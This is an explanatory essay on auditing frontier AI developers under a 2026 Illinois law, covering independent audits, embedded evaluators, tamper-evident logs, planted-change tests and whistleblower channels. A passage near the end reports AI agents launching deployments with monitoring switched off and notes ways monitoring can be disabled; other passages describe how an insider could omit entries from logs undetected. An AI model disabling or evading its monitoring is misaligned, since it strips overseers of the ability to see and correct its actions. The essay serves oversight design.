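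The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the developer must give the auditor reasonably necessary materials and can't make payment depend on the result.

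In principle, such an auditor could ask for records from any channel. But the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* centres on catastrophic risk, along with cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models. An auditor might reasonably ask who can replace a deployed model or change its training data, but checking whether the model is fair to printer companies would be well outside the audit's purpose. DLA Piper (2026) also notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. Developers must keep these reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but that rule doesn't by itself preserve datasets or prompts.

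**Embedded evaluators.** *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could reach more than any of the laws do, including answers to labelers in a chat room, rejected synthetic data and the logs of a training run in progress. What they actually reach will depend on the access each company gives them and what they may publish.

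Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence in what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far. The assessors had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped midway.

### When the keeper of the log is the suspect

An auditor usually gets the log from the company that wrote it. The company has every reason to help if the suspect is an engineer, but if the suspect heads the team that runs the log, or is an executive above that team, the auditor needs evidence that was outside that person's control.

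If an outsider saves the log's hashes, the keeper can't rewrite old entries unnoticed but can still leave something out. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve dataset changes and the deployment of new models. Then the keeper would have to deceive or recruit the others, although an executive might be able to pressure all of them.

The auditor can also test the log with planted changes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how many deliberately inserted flaws get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They note that American airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. An embedded evaluator could arrange for harmless changes to a dataset and check whether they appear in the log. If the log misses 5% of changes at random, 60 such tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the problem. The tests would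 not catch a dishonest log keeper who records all 60 planted changes and omits only their own.

To find a selective omission, the auditor needs a second record from someone other than the developer. If the developer rents its computers, the company that owns them can report how much computing power the developer used, and the auditor can compare that with the runs in the log. A large unexplained gap could mean an unrecorded training run. A short fine-tuning run on printer answers might be too small to notice, and changing a system prompt takes almost no extra computing power.

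When AI agents do the work, they may be able to affect the software that logs their actions. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off, and that Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring". Monitors may also share the blind spots of the agents they watch. A log is therefore more convincing if it is kept on a system the agents can't change and a different company's model, or a person, reviews part of it.

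Sometimes an employee's memory is the only independent record. Illinois will require large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees who report a concern must get monthly updates, and officers and directors must get a summary every quarter. If the suspect is one of those officers, the summary could warn them. Covered employees can instead call the state attorney general's hotline.
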